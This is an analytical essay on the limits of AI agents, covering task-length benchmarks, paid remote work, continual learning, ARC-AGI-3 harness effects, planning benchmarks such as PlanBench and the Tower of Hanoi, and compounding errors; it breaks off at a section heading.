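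METR has listed other ways its tasks differ from real work. None of the tasks involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake heavily. Witkin quotes this list in *Against the METR graph* to argue that the benchmark is nearly useless for judging how soon AI might replace knowledge workers. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) adds that in real workplaces, goals may change during a project and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

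These differences are good reasons to expect agents to succeed less often on real work than on the benchmark. They don't show that the real-work horizon must stop growing or grow more slowly, so Witkin's conclusion goes too far. If performance on tidy and untidy tasks rose together, the benchmark would overstate what agents can do today but still give a useful estimate of how fast they are improving.

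### Paid remote work and office tasks

OpenAI's and Google's data come from programmers and AI researchers, who are better than most people at using agents. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI launched in October 2025, tests agents on paid freelance work from a wider range of fields. It contains 240 projects in areas such as product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with that of the professional who did the original job and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

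At launch, the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5 per cent of the projects. Most of these take a professional many hours, and partly finished work counts as a failure because a client pays for a finished product. The launch score predates the models of 2026, so it doesn't show what they can do now. It does show that agents could rarely complete this kind of work on their own, even when they already scored highly on programming benchmarks.

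The unevenness seems to persist. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026), a *Fortune* newsletter from 24 November 2026, reported among the week's news that some models were getting better at scientific judgement while many remained poor at basic office tasks. "Many" leaves room for a few models that do well, so this is weaker evidence about the frontier than about the models most offices might use.

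### The research intern

OpenAI describes its agents' abilities much more positively. In the September post, it said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

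The claim about the intern is compatible with the low success rates because its definition includes human direction. Extending the October curve to tasks of three working days suggests that an agent would complete about 17 per cent of them unaided, though this extrapolation is uncertain. The rate could be much higher if a researcher checks on the agent from time to time. OpenAI has shown that its agents are useful assistants on long tasks, but not that they can replace an unsupervised junior researcher.

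The open-ended part of research remains harder still. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a test in which agents spent up to six days on questions from two unpublished papers. The original authors rejected both results. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its coding agents wrote, and it says people still set the research priorities.

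Anthropic uses a measure between assistance and full autonomy. According to The Rundown AI, the company counts Claude as "leading" a piece of work if it completes most of the task from a broad prompt under human supervision. By that standard, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude itself produced some of the ratings, and a supervised task may include the kind of rescue that OpenAI's November figures exclude. Even so, such a large increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that autonomy has stopped improving.

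OpenAI's researchers have also given agents far more work. In October, each ran them for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, about 11 times as much as in May. At the company's list prices, the median researcher's usage cost $2,400 a day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026), discussing a similar earlier figure, cautions that running time measures how much work people give agents, not how many people the agents could replace. Running time also includes any hours an agent spends on a wrong approach.

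Better evidence of the agents' value comes from what researchers would give up to keep them. OpenAI asked 101 employees to imagine trading part of their team for three months of access to the best coding agents, and the median answer was 40 per cent of the team's staff. If output is proportional to the number of people, a team that can lose 40 per cent of its staff without being worse off has become about 1.7 times as productive per person. That is close to Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 for the spring and far below the factor of 12 in Anthropic's informal polls. This evidence is still limited, because the trade was hypothetical.

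Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports another poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. Their choice is consistent with low autonomy, because an assistant that often needs help may still be more useful than one that seldom does. A researcher can correct an agent within minutes and run several at once.

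Long software projects provide the strongest counterexamples to the 16-minute figure. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that Google's agents are helping to move large programs from C and C++ to Rust, including some with more than 800,000 lines of code. A person would need far longer than a working day to rewrite a program of that size.

Moving a program to another language suits an agent unusually well. The existing program defines what the new one has to do and supplies much of the context that a normal request leaves out. Engineers can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results. They can also divide the work into thousands of small pieces, and an agent can retry any piece that fails a test. Success on such a project shows that length alone doesn't prevent current agents from finishing the work, but it is evidence of autonomy only to the extent that engineers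 could leave the agents unsupervised.

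## Slow learning from new experience

A new employee usually picks up a project's unwritten context within a few months. Sceptics doubt that AI models can do the same. They argue that models need far more examples than people to learn a skill, which researchers call poor sample efficiency, and that a released model doesn't keep what it learns from its users. Either problem could exist without the other, and either alone would make an AI assistant a poor colleague.

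### How much text a child needs

A child hears very roughly 100 million words by early adolescence, or 130 million tokens at about 1.3 tokens per word. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 11,000 times as many. A training run of 10^26 operations uses about 18 trillion tokens, about 140,000 times as many as the child hears.

The comparison is unfair to the models. Children see and handle the things people talk about, although this can't fully explain the difference, since blind children also learn to speak well. Evolution shaped the child's brain before birth, whereas a model's parameters start as random numbers. A language model also learns much more than a child, including dozens of languages and a good deal of law, medicine and programming.

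People may also use more computation on each word they hear. In a comment on a Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) essay, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime. Spread over 130 million tokens, that is about 400 times as much computation per token as in the 18-trillion-token training run. Most of the brain's work has nothing to do with language, so the figure is only suggestive, but models might be able to learn from less text if developers used more compute on each token. Greenblatt infers that a developer who could match the best human learners with the same amount of compute as the brain could build a vastly superhuman system on existing hardware.

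A fairer comparison is between an educated person and a pretrained model learning something new. A good model can usually use an invented notation correctly after seeing three examples, about as quickly as a person can. Reinforcement learning takes far more practice, and Khatri's models worked through more mathematics problems than any student does. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental.

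### What happens to a lesson after release

Companies normally keep a model's weights (its parameters) fixed after release. Whatever a user teaches the model has to fit into its context window, the text it can process at once. Models learn within that window by following corrections, imitating examples and avoiding approaches that failed earlier in the conversation, but this doesn't change their weights.

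A longer window helps only up to a point. Suppose an employee reads and hears 30,000 words on each of 250 working days. That comes to about 10 million tokens a year, ten times what a one-million-token window can hold. Software can get round the limit by saving notes and documents outside the model and copying them into the window when they seem relevant. This works well for facts, such as a customer's address, but less well for skills that people can't easily put into words, and it fails when the software doesn't find the right note.

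The more direct solution is to keep training the model on its new experience. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a model trains on something new. A model with two weights, whose output is w1 × x1 + w2 × x2, can show how this happens. In task A, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the correct answer is 2, and training has set both weights to 1. In task B, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the correct answer is 3. Because the second input is 0, training on task B changes only w1, which rises to 3. The model now solves task B, but its answer to task A has gone from 2 to 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, but training on task B alone doesn't find them because it doesn't penalise errors on task A.

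The same thing happens in large models because most of their billions of weights serve many skills at once. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts by adjusting all its weights, and its score on a set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89 per cent. Developers can prevent much of this by mixing old examples into the new training. In the two-weight model, alternating between the tasks leads to 3 and −1. But repeating a large sample of old material for every new lesson is expensive, and a company would also have to retest the altered model before customers could rely on it.

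### Patel's argument about jobs

Patel set out the economic consequences in June 2025, in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that Greenblatt commented on. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast through tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and he rated the results five out of ten. His human editors had also needed to learn his taste, but unlike the models, they improved with practice. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions became good after he had rewritten several paragraphs, but the improvement was lost when the session ended.

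Patel compared using a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who get one attempt each. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student tries to play from the notes, which would never be good enough. He concluded that if AI progress stopped altogether, existing models would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment, because they could do many of the subtasks but could not build up the context that a job requires. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role.

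Greenblatt shares Patel's rough timeline but thinks the problem is less fundamental. In his view, people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but these are differences of degree and are shrinking. He thinks some ordinary further training would probably have solved the podcast tasks, and that other limits hold models back first in most useful work. At the time, agents could not match software engineers who had three hours for a task, and he blamed poor agency and general confusion more than a lack of learning.

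A test from October 2025 seemed to support Patel. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, divides general intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities. One is long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. A typical task is to summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user shared the day before. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 per cent on every part of long-term memory storage.

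The effect of a zero score for memory depends on how the scores are combined. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none on memory gets 90 per cent with an ordinary average, but zero with a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) favours measures like the geometric mean, in which strength in one area can't make up for a complete lack of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, also objects to equal weights, and describes long context windows and external search as ways to "fake persistence".

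That criticism is too harsh for practical purposes. A user who wants a summary of yesterday's chapter doesn't care whether the information was in the weights or in a file. The score is also a poor measure of the pace of change, because a test on which every model gets zero can't detect small improvements. But no one can yet show that external memory replaces the judgement the editor gradually acquires, which is the part Patel cares about.

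### Learning an unfamiliar game

The best-known test of how quickly models learn in unfamiliar settings is ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games from François Chollet and Mike Knoop's ARC Prize Foundation. According to the benchmark's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use at most five keys, an undo command and a click on a cell. The games have no instructions or stated goal, so players have to work out by experiment what the moves do and what counts as winning, then apply what they learned on harder levels. The designers excluded words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help as little as possible.

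The organisers score each completed level by dividing the human baseline, roughly the median number of moves among testers who finished it, by the model's number of moves and squaring the result. A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. If the baseline is 20 moves on each of five levels, and a model takes 20, 25, 40 and 40 on the first four and never finishes the last, its level scores are 100, 64, 25, 25 and 0 per cent. With weights from 1 to 5, it gets about 27 per cent for the game, although it completed four of the five levels.

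ARC Prize states that humans can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two of ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official results.

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. By July, Claude Opus 5 had raised the record to 30.2 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September, which is probably above the average tester's score. Squaring exaggerates such gains somewhat, since a model that cuts its moves from three times the human number to 1.25 times raises its score from 11 to 64 per cent. But ARC Prize found that recent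 models mostly either fail to understand a game or understand it and play about as efficiently as people, so most of the rise seems to come from understanding more games.

Companies may have achieved part of their progress on ARC-AGI-3 by training on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning's results can't show what data Anthropic used, but if the company did use thousands of practice games, the model would have become good at learning this kind of game through the slow, data-hungry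 training that critics complain about. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes this approach and argues that building skills in advance would be pointless if models were about to learn them on the job.

### The same model with a better memory

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent on the same day because it was tested with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each screen and passes its moves to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company. It lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to write, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own tools for managing the context window. For Astra, these tools preserve the private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise a long session when it nears the window's limit.

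OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. The harness used at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again from a record of moves and short notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletion, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

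The Standard harness resembles Patel's saxophone lesson, with each move going to a new student who has only the previous student's notes. Under that constraint, 62.7 per cent is impressive, and the jump to 99.9 per cent with the same weights shows that most of the remaining failures came from lost information rather than an inability to learn the games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, so a usable history apparently mattered more than longer reasoning about each move.

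In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that are open to all customers, as long as the company reports them and the cost, but rules out software built for the benchmark. By that standard, the 99.9 per cent is a fair measure of the product, even if a company's own harness could be seen as an unfair advantage, but the Standard score is better for comparing models.

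Later results repeat the pattern. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results* with those Faisal (2026) reported on 6 December in *ARC Prize 2026*. The results page doesn't list the harness for Claude Fable 5.2, but the score presumably comes from an adapter because it is far above Faisal's Standard figure.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
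| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The ability isn't yet common among smaller models. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of static puzzles, but only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The ability is also expensive. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

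With the adapter and at its highest reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The criticism that models have poor sample efficiency therefore no longer holds for games of this kind, at least after training. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) cautions that move counts describe a system's behaviour but don't show how it adapts. Reasoning doesn't count as a move, so a model might plan for far longer than any person before each one.

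None of this settles whether models can learn a job. Most ARC-AGI-3 games take people only a few minutes, their rules never change, and a player can write those rules down in a few lines, as Astra did in its own algebraic shorthand. A player can also win each game without using anything learned in the previous one. An editor's sense of what an audience enjoys is much harder to summarise, and Patel found that summaries could fail even in programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would sometimes undo an improvement he had worked out with it because the summary of their session left out the reason for the change. Better context management can prevent such omissions, but it is unclear whether it can preserve a skill that nobody has managed to describe.

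### Training that continues after release

Researchers have several methods for putting new experience into the weights. One of the most discussed is *Nested Learning* (2025), by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google. In an ordinary language model, the context changes with every token and the weights never change after training. *Nested Learning* adds memories that change at speeds between these extremes. For example, one block of weights might update every 1,000 tokens and another every 100,000. Recent details can then overwrite one another in the fast block while the slow block keeps older knowledge.

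The researchers built a model called Hope on this principle. It did better than standard models of the same size at predicting text, answering common-sense questions and finding details in long documents. But the models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a commercial model, and the tests didn't measure whether Hope could learn over months of work with the same colleagues.

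Lin's sparse memory method limits forgetting more directly. It gives the model a large bank of memory slots. When the model is trained on new facts, the method changes only the slots that the model uses much more for those facts than for ordinary text. The model learned as many facts as with full training, but its score on the older questions fell by 11 per cent instead of 89. This is strong evidence that catastrophic forgetting isn't inevitable, although learning isolated facts is easier than learning a trade.

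A third approach has the model write its own training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write out what followed from it and train on the result. They used reinforcement learning to reward notes that led to better answers. Without access to the passage, the model answered 47 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. When the researchers repeated the process with one passage after another, the model gradually forgot the earlier ones.

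Some competitors in the ARC contests also change a model's weights during the test, training it briefly on each puzzle's examples before it answers. This raised the best score on the original ARC puzzles to 53.5 per cent in 2024, but the method is meant to solve the puzzle at hand, not to build lasting knowledge. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a May 2026 entry with a self-reported score of 63.1 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, using weights that carry over from one game to the next. The public games are a poor test of learning, however, because anyone can study them beforehand.

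Commercial products mostly rely on the context window. OpenAI says it runs its models in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, with retained reasoning and summaries. No leading developer is publicly known to sell a general-purpose model that rewrites its weights for each customer. The code editor Cursor came closer in 2025 by retraining, several times a day, the small model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using records of which suggestions people had accepted. But that model learned from its users as a group, and its task was narrow and gave immediate feedback.

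Such pooled learning could eventually give AI an advantage over people. Patel expects models that learn on the job to combine the lessons of all their copies, so that a single system would in effect practise every occupation at once. But he no longer expects a sudden leap. In December 2025 he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that companies would probably release an early form of continual learning within a year, but that reaching the human level could take another five to ten. A co-writer of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, had replied to his June essay with even odds that the problem would be solved by the end of 2028, because AI systems able to do AI research would help solve it. The two forecasts differ mainly in how much of that research AI will be doing by then.

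## Weak planning

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to a goal without breaking any rules. In an unfamiliar game, a player has to discover the rules first. Critics have long argued that language models can only imitate plans they have read, and for several years test results supported this claim.

A problem from *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) shows why planning is hard. A robot arm can lift one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. At the start, block 3 is on block 1, block 1 is on block 4, and block 2 is by itself on the table. The goal is to have block 2 on block 4 and block 3 on block 1. Block 3 is already in place, but the arm has to move it to reach block 4, so a solver that never undoes a completed part of the goal would fail. The shortest plan has four moves: block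 3 to the table, block 1 to the table, block 2 onto block 4, and block 3 back onto block 1.

Predicting one token at a time seems poorly suited to planning, because a model can't delete what it has written and the right first move may depend on a conflict that appears only several moves later. Written reasoning largely removes this problem. A reasoning model can consider putting block 1 on block 2, work out that block 2 would then be stuck, and try the table instead. The final answer can leave out the bad idea, even though it stays in the reasoning. A model can also look ahead before it writes. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when composing rhyming verse, activated possible rhyme words before it began the line.

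### PlanBench and the disguised blocks

Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University built *PlanBench* (2022) to test whether language models can reason about actions and their effects. Even GPT-4, the better of the two models in their initial comparison, did badly on most of the block-stacking tests.

A disguised version keeps the rules but replaces the names, so that "pick up" might become "attack". A conventional planning program solves both versions equally well because it uses only the formal rules. A model that relies mainly on remembered texts about stacking blocks gets little help from them in the disguised version. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and almost none of the disguised ones. When Valmeekam and colleagues tested an early version of o1 in 2024, it solved 98 per cent of the ordinary problems and 53 per cent of the disguised ones, but only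 about a quarter of a set of problems that needed at least 20 steps.

People would probably also do worse if every word in a puzzle meant something else, so a lower score on the disguised version doesn't prove that a model can't plan. But the changed words are a much weaker explanation for GPT-4's near-total failure.

### Frontier models against planning programs

PlanBench's block problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used problems with up to 477 blocks, some with known plans of more than 1,000 steps. It tested language models on 45 new tasks in each of eight areas, including delivering packages, running a lift and coordinating planetary rovers. The models had one attempt at each task and no tools, and a program checked every plan. The paper compared them with three planning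 programs, which had 30 minutes per task. Scorpion Maidu and DecStar had each won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, and LAMA is an older standard program.

| System | Solved, of 360 | Solved with names disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
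| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's written reasoning shows that, despite the disguise, it often recognised four of the eight areas from their structure alone, so it may have drawn on similar problems in its training data. But recognition can't explain most of its success, because in the four areas it never recognised, the disguise only reduced the number of tasks it solved from 141 to 134.

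Gemini's overall lead comes from two areas with repetitive plans, making sandwiches for children and collecting spanners to tighten nuts. In the other six areas together, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini 156. The test also accepted any valid plan, however long. Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and rebuilt the stacks, which works but can waste many moves. Corrêa and colleagues note that conventional programs still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan, and that they typically need seconds on a single processor core, while the models need large clusters of chips. These are good reasons to keep using planning programs, but the old claim that language models cannot plan no longer holds for problems of this kind.

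Smaller models have a more specific weakness. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), and found two separate abilities. The first is judging single steps, such as whether a robot arm can lift block 1 now, and the second is judging the problem as a whole, such as whether a situation can ever arise or whether every successful plan has to pass through it. In the statistical model that fitted best, the chance of a correct answer is the product of a probability for each ability. If those probabilities are 95 and 30 per cent, a language model answers correctly 28.5 per cent of the time, and raising the first to 99 per cent increases this only to 29.7 per cent.

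Larger models and longer reasoning improved the judgement of single steps but hardly changed the judgement of the whole. Seven of the eight models that could use software to keep files of visited positions and dead ends were no more accurate overall with it than with ordinary reasoning. These results don't contradict Corrêa's, because Gemini 3.1 Pro is a far stronger model and a solver can often find a plan without being able to tell which goals are impossible. But an agent that can't recognise impossible goals may work on one for days.

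### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known evidence against planning in reasoning models comes from a June 2025 Apple paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues. *The Illusion of Thinking* tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles whose size can be increased step by step. One of them is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never lie on a smaller one.

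To move n disks, the player has to move the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, then the largest, and then the smaller ones back on top of it. Each additional disk doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, which gives 2^n − 1 moves for n disks. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

Ordinary models did as well as or better than reasoning models on the easiest puzzles. Reasoning helped on harder ones, but beyond a certain size both kinds of model failed almost every time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more reasoning, then less as they neared collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be running into fundamental barriers.

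Marcus drew a stronger conclusion in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in *Communications of the ACM*. He pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with AI in 1957, so the chance that models like Claude or o3 would lead to artificial general intelligence seemed remote. He conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but said that people invented computers to do such work.

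### What survives the replies

Some critics blamed the failures on the limit on answer length. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens runs out of space at 12 or 13 disks. That limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the full solution takes about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes earlier and suggests that models cut their answers short to avoid long lists. But Apple's team found that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40, which doesn't look like an answer cut short. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at about eight disks.

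The critics were right about another puzzle, river crossing. Pairs of actors and agents must cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Apple counted the models' answers to these cases as failures. Apple dropped these cases in a revised version of the paper and noted that the models mostly failed with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs, and with a boat for four it reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, because very few safe crossings are available. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and the failures with three pairs were a weakness of particular models.

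Models also did much better when they could write a program. In a small number of trials, Lawsen asked several of them for code that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves, and they nearly always succeeded. Apple's team objects that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. That objection is fair for a textbook puzzle but less persuasive against an experiment in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025). Without tools, o4-mini sometimes answered that solvable river crossings were impossible. With Python, it attempted a crossing with 20 pairs, simulated its first method, found that it failed, and switched to one that worked. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, ran a faulty method and didn't detect the fault. This was a single case, but testing a plan and replacing it is a large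 part of what people mean by planning.

The sudden collapse is weak evidence of a barrier, because the number of moves grows so fast with each added disk. A solver that made each move correctly 99 per cent of the time would finish the puzzle 53 per cent of the time with six disks and only 8 per cent of the time with eight. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) gave three models a rule that fixes every move, so the models had nothing to plan. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and it followed a curve that the researchers had derived by assuming that small errors accumulate. One of the researchers works at Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models.

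The finding that holds up is that the reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably carry out a long mechanical procedure without tools, even when they had the instructions. Newer models still have this weakness to some degree. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports abrupt drops in accuracy across nine puzzles for models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. But this is a problem of execution, and engineers can work around it. One system completed more than a million Tower of Hanoi moves without an error. The drop in reasoning effort is also real, but nobody has established whether it reflects a limit of the method or a behavior that training could change.

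### LeCun and world models

Yann LeCun's objection to language models would stand even if they scored well on puzzles. In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he argued that planning requires a world model, a learned component that predicts what will happen after a given action. A system with a world model can imagine several sequences of actions, compare the predicted outcomes with its goal, carry out the first step of the best sequence and plan again. LeCun thinks text contains too little information about the physical world for a system to learn such a model from it, so the system should learn largely from video and from acting. He also argues that errors compound when a language model writes token by token.

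LeCun's colleagues at Meta built a system of this kind, V-JEPA 2, and trained it on more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan a robot arm's movements in places that were not in its training data, and it moved unfamiliar objects successfully in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, a company devoted to world models, and has not softened his view of language models since.

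Language models sometimes form an internal picture of a world they know only from text. Kenneth Li and colleagues showed this in 2022 with a small model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they changed that activity to represent a different position, the model's moves changed to match. But such pictures can be badly wrong even when the answers are right. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. It almost always gave valid routes, yet the street map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, the model's accuracy fell from nearly 100 to 67 per cent.

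High scores on familiar problems are therefore poor evidence of a sound world model. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), a model with 9 billion parameters learned to produce nearly perfect plans for problems like those in its training data, as Vafa's model did until the streets changed. Models may also fail to use information they represent internally. Huang and colleagues trained a simple program to judge from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was valid. The program was right 66 per cent of the time on average, while the models' stated judgements were right only 50 per cent of the time.

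LeCun's argument is strongest for robots and other systems that have to predict physical events. It is weaker for Corrêa's tasks, because the prompt states every rule and the model can work out the consequences in writing. Its strength is somewhere in between for a system that plans a scientific project or a business, since much of the information needed for prediction is available in text, but nobody can supply a complete list of rules.

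### From puzzles to open projects

In every puzzle so far, the goal is fixed, the actions are known and a program can check the result, so a language model and a conventional program can divide the work. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), the model translates a problem into a formal description and the program finds the plan. Models that planned directly still had difficulty as the number of objects grew. If the goal changes, the program can reuse the rules in the formal description to find a new plan.

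Most real projects lack such a description. A team developing a product may discover halfway through that customers want something else, and have to decide which finished work to keep and whether the project is still worthwhile. No program can verify that decision, and its quality may become clear only after months. Good results on closed puzzles show that a model can work out the consequences of known rules, which real projects also require, but not that it can choose a sensible goal or notice when the old one has become pointless.

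Simulated businesses cover part of this gap. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge, and deliveries may fail. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model when the benchmark launched in November 2025, finished with about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 a few months later. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000. The goal of making money never changes, and these scores predate the strongest current models. Still, they show that models which rivalled planning programs on formal tasks were far from good at managing a simple business.

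Measurements of projects with changing goals are much scarcer. The data on agents at OpenAI come closest, but they mix planning with coding, missing context and unclear instructions, and they include little high-level planning. A low success rate on such work could therefore have many causes besides poor planning, and a high one could owe much to the plans of the people who assigned the work.

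## Poor error correction over long tasks

An agent with a good plan can still fail because of one mistake it doesn't notice. People make mistakes on long projects too, but they find and fix most of them before the end. The length of task a model can finish depends largely on how well it can find and fix its own mistakes.

### LeCun's argument from compounding errors

At a New York University debate in March 2023, Yann LeCun presented the pessimistic case as a formula, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model produces each token from the ones before it, so a mistake becomes part of the text that the model continues. If each step of a task is right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the result, the chance of completing n steps is p^n. An agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right would complete a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time, and a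 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

According to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), this formula assumes that the chance of a mistake stays the same throughout the task and that the model never corrects its mistakes. If the model instead catches and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and the success rate over 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent.

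Repairing a fixed share of errors only postpones the decline. The same agent's success rate falls back to 37 per cent when the task has 1,000 steps. To have an even chance of finishing 10,000 steps, it would have to repair 99.3 per cent of its errors. An agent can also introduce new errors while checking its work. If it repairs nine errors in ten but spoils one correct step in 200, its success rate over 100 steps is only 55 per cent.

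LeCun meant the formula to apply to tokens, but at that level it conflicts with experience. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the answer, a model that wrote 50,000 tokens of reasoning would be right less than 1 per cent of the time. Yet o1 and later reasoning models became more accurate as they reasoned for longer, so most mistakes in their reasoning can't have ruined the answer. The formula still holds for uncorrected errors, so success on a long task depends on how many of those remain.

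### The half-life of an agent

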